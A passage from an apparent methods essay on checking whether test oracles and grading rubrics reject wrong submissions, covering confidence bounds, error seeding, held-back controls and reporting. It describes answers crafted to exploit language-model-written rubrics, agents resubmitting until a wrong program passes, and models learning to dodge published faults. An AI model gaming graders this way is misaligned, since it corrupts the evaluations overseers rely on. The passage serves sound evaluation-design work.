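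The remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each family. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends the same for drug trials, with the 3/*n* rule applied separately to groups defined by age or sex. Ten rejections out of ten in one family give a bound of 26%. With six such families, each bound would have to be 38% for all six to hold together with at least 95% confidence.

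A corpus can't include a family of faults nobody has thought of, but a random sample of wrong submissions can indicate how common such faults are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a preprint about bugs that software users encounter, bases this kind of estimate on the number of bugs seen exactly once. If many faults have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. For example, if reviewers sort 200 wrong submissions by fault and find 12 faults that occur only once, the estimate is that 12/200, or 6%, of future wrong submissions will have a fault the reviewers haven't seen.

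The preprint reports tests of this estimate on artificial populations, where the true unseen share is known. With 20 equally common bugs and 100 encounters, the true share averages 0.59% and the estimate averages 0.62%. In practice, reviewers have to recognise each wrong submission, so the estimate leaves out any fault they would overlook.

### Controls that a bad oracle also passes

These bounds don't account for how hard the programs are to reject. A defective oracle with a 99% chance of rejecting each of 36 easy controls will reject all 36 about 70% of the time, so a perfect score on them is little evidence that an oracle is sound. Rejecting ten harder controls is much better evidence, because a defective oracle with a 50% chance of rejecting each one will reject all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

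Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in the preprint *ImpossibleRubrics* that one of their controls was too easy. The oracles they studied are rubrics, written by language models, that list criteria and points for grading written answers. The benchmark has 169 tasks whose questions can't be answered from the documents supplied. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave full marks on a criterion for answering "0.0%". An answer written to exploit that rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

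On 150 of these tasks, such attacks succeeded against 8–26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. But a rubric could defeat every attack by rewarding any noncommittal answer. Qin and colleagues therefore added 48 answerable questions, each with a correct answer, a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. Three models each wrote a rubric for every question, and the correct answer scored highest under all 144 rubrics.

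Qin and colleagues then ran the same check on a rubric they knew was bad, which rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging, whatever the question. Attacks had succeeded against it on 64% of 45 hard tasks, yet it graded all 36 cases on the answerable questions correctly. Because it penalises hedging, it was likely to mark down needless refusals. The confident wrong answers should have been a harder test, but apparently they weren't persuasive enough. The researchers therefore treat the check as a minimum test that can detect only a grossly defective rubric.

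They had also tried to make the refusals harder to detect by having a language model tailor them to each rubric. In 11 of 36 cases, the model declined to write a misleading refusal and gave the correct answer instead. The scoring rule counted those cases as rubric failures, although the rubrics were not at fault. The rubrics scored the other 25 cases correctly.

Test developers can check their own corpora in the same way, by running them through an oracle with a known weakness. For a corpus of billing programs, they could use Suite 1 for the currency service, which fixes the exchange rate at 1.0. If Suite 1 rejects every program, the programs are too easy to reject for the corpus to reveal that weakness.

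### Planting faults to estimate how many remain

The difficulty of the controls matters even more when testers use them to estimate how many faults they have missed. In 1972, Harlan Mills described a method called error seeding. A tester plants known faults in a program, runs the tests, and counts how many planted and native faults they find. Native faults are the ones that were already there. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) gives the estimate of the total number of native faults as

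$$E=\frac{I\,S}{K},$$

where *S* is the number of planted faults, *K* is the number of those that the tests found, and *I* is the number of native faults found. Suppose the tests find 16 of 20 planted faults and 8 native ones. They found 80% of the planted faults. If they also found 80% of the native faults, there were 10 in all, and two remain.

The same method could work for a benchmark. An evaluator could mix 20 known-bad programs into the submissions that passed, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 16 of the 20 and correctly identified 8 real submissions as wrong, the evaluator would estimate that 10 real submissions were wrong in total.

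When the tests find every planted fault and no more than *E* native ones, NBS gives the confidence that there are at most *E* native faults in total as

$$\frac{S}{S+E+1}.$$

To derive the formula for *E* = 0, suppose the program has one native fault and the tests are equally likely to find the faults in any order. The chance that they find all *S* planted faults before the native one is 1/(*S* + 1). If the tests have found all 19 planted faults and no native ones, that chance is 1/20, so the formula gives 95% confidence that the program has no native faults.

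That is a strong conclusion to draw from 19 planted faults. It assumes that native faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the tests in the first example found 80% of planted faults but only 40% of native ones, the 8 native faults they found would be 40% of 20, leaving 12 undetected instead of 2.

Without such an assumption, counts of real bugs may give no upper limit on the total. *PROBE* (2026) modelled how quickly maintainers of 17 projects fixed bugs that had been present at a chosen starting point. The maintainers had fixed 2,445 of these bugs. A curve in which no bugs remained and a curve with a long tail of later fixes fitted the data equally well. The paper concluded that 2,445 was a lower bound on the number present at the start, and that the data gave no finite upper bound.

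Experiments give the equal-difficulty assumption only partial support. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a study of 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Both planted and native errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which suggests the two kinds are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a native one.

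*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, which search for bugs by trying many inputs, on 20 programs. Many of the bugs came from LAVA, a tool that inserts them automatically. The inserted bugs tended to lie on a program's main path, and fuzzers could find LAVA's bugs with simple techniques such as a dictionary of values to try. If planted bugs are easier to find than native ones, error seeding underestimates how many native bugs remain.

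*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) views artificial faults more favourably, arguing that the number of surviving mutants closely tracks the number of remaining defects. It reasons that mutation covers every small error of the chosen kinds, and that tests which catch small errors also catch most larger ones (the coupling effect). This argument depends on how well mutants represent real faults, which studies of Defects4J and later collections have not settled.

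### When the tests fit the corpus too closely

A developer can get a perfect score by writing a test for each program in the corpus. In the error-seeding example, four new tests could catch the four planted faults that the old tests missed. If the new tests find no more native faults, the estimated total of native faults falls from 10 to 8. That estimate implies that the tests have found every native fault, although two remain undetected.

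Publishing a corpus creates another problem, because AI models may train on it. A model that writes tests could memorize the published programs and target them without getting better at testing. A model that writes submissions could learn to avoid the published faults while still making others. The programs remain wrong, so they can still show that a later release of an oracle has lost a check. But the share the oracle rejects becomes a poorer guide to its performance on new submissions.

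Liang and colleagues say that published faults can leak through training data, documents that a model looks up while working, existing tests and the evaluation's own files. They recommend that developers who guard against leaks state which of these routes they have covered.

Submissions can also adapt to the oracle. Suppose an oracle accepts 1% of wrong programs, and an agent can keep trying until a program passes, then submit only that one. If its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 wrong programs passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An agent that learns from each rejection may need far fewer attempts. A 1% false acceptance rate therefore doesn't protect against an agent with unlimited attempts.

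The rubrics in *ImpossibleRubrics* also did much better when nobody was trying to exploit them. A model that had not seen the rubrics wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the rubric always gave the top score to an honest one. Thirteen successes give an upper bound of 21% on the failure rate. An attacker that could read the rubrics succeeded on 36–98% of the 45 hard tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the hard tasks were ones on which earlier rubrics had failed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, an evaluation's failure rate on ordinary mistakes may be far lower than its failure rate on submissions written to exploit it.

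### Keeping some controls back

Developers can reduce overfitting by hiding part of the corpus from everyone who writes the tests, then scoring the tests on that part. Du and colleagues did this with half of their GPU mutants. When a model writes the tests, Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the hidden faults out of its training, prompts and feedback.

It is better to split the corpus by fault than by program. If 15 of the 30 sorting programs that lose repeated keys are held back, a test written for the other 15 will also catch the ones held back. Holding back every program with the same fault is more demanding, because it shows whether the tests can catch a kind of mistake their developer did not have in mind.

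The weaknesses that controls expose can also depend on which model wrote them. Qin and colleagues had chosen their hard tasks using attacks written by a Claude Opus model, so they repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5. Against rubrics written by Opus 5, the Claude attacks succeeded on 16 of 45 tasks and the GPT-5.5 attacks on 15, but only 12 tasks were common to both. GPT-5.5 therefore exposed three weak rubrics that the Claude model had missed, bringing the total to 19.

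Once a developer has seen a held-back wrong program get through and added a test for it, that program is no longer independent of the tests, and someone has to replace it. Yao and colleagues' audit cost roughly $21 per refuted trial. At that rate, the 59 programs needed for a 5% bound would cost about $1,240 for each family of faults, before any human review.

Keeping the known-bad programs secret also has drawbacks, because developers can't use them to improve their tests and outsiders can't check that they are really wrong. Publishing the programs after they have been replaced would at least let outsiders check them later.

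New controls may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the oracle has got worse. Running some of the old controls alongside the new ones helps show whether the oracle or the difficulty of the controls has changed. If the oracle is a language model, small changes in the score may be noise. When Qin and colleagues scored 22 tasks again under identical conditions, three verdicts changed.

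### What to report

A statement such as "our tests rejected all 155 wrong programs" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. A fuller report would give:

- The source of the programs, and whether their authors had seen the tests. It should also say whether anyone removed programs because the oracle accepted them.
- The number of programs and distinct faults in each family, with the number rejected. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, attacks succeeded against 13% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8. The figure was 52% for questions with insufficient evidence and zero for questions with a false premise.
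- The evidence for each label, such as a witness, and who checked it. Qin and colleagues kept 45 attacks and their scores fixed, and changed only the model that judged whether each answer was dishonest. The share of successful attacks was 33% with one judge, 67% with another and 76% with a third.
- The false rejection rate on a varied set of correct programs, alongside the false acceptance rate. Correcting a benchmark's pass rate requires both.
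- The share of faults held back from the people and models that wrote the tests, with separate results for those faults.

For a constructed corpus of 155 billing programs, the main results might look like this. Each held-back fault is represented by one program.

| Family | Programs | Distinct faults | Faults held back | Held-back faults rejected | 95% upper bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
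| Wrong amount | 120 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 14% |
| Hidden ledger error | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Duplicate or missing record | 20 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 73% |

The bounds assume that the developer chose the held-back faults at random within each family. They are wide because the developer held back only 31 faults. If the suite also accepted all 25 programs in a varied set of correct ones, the upper bound on its false rejection rate would be 11%, again assuming a random sample. The two duplicate or missing records that got through are definite gaps, and the developer can start by fixing those.
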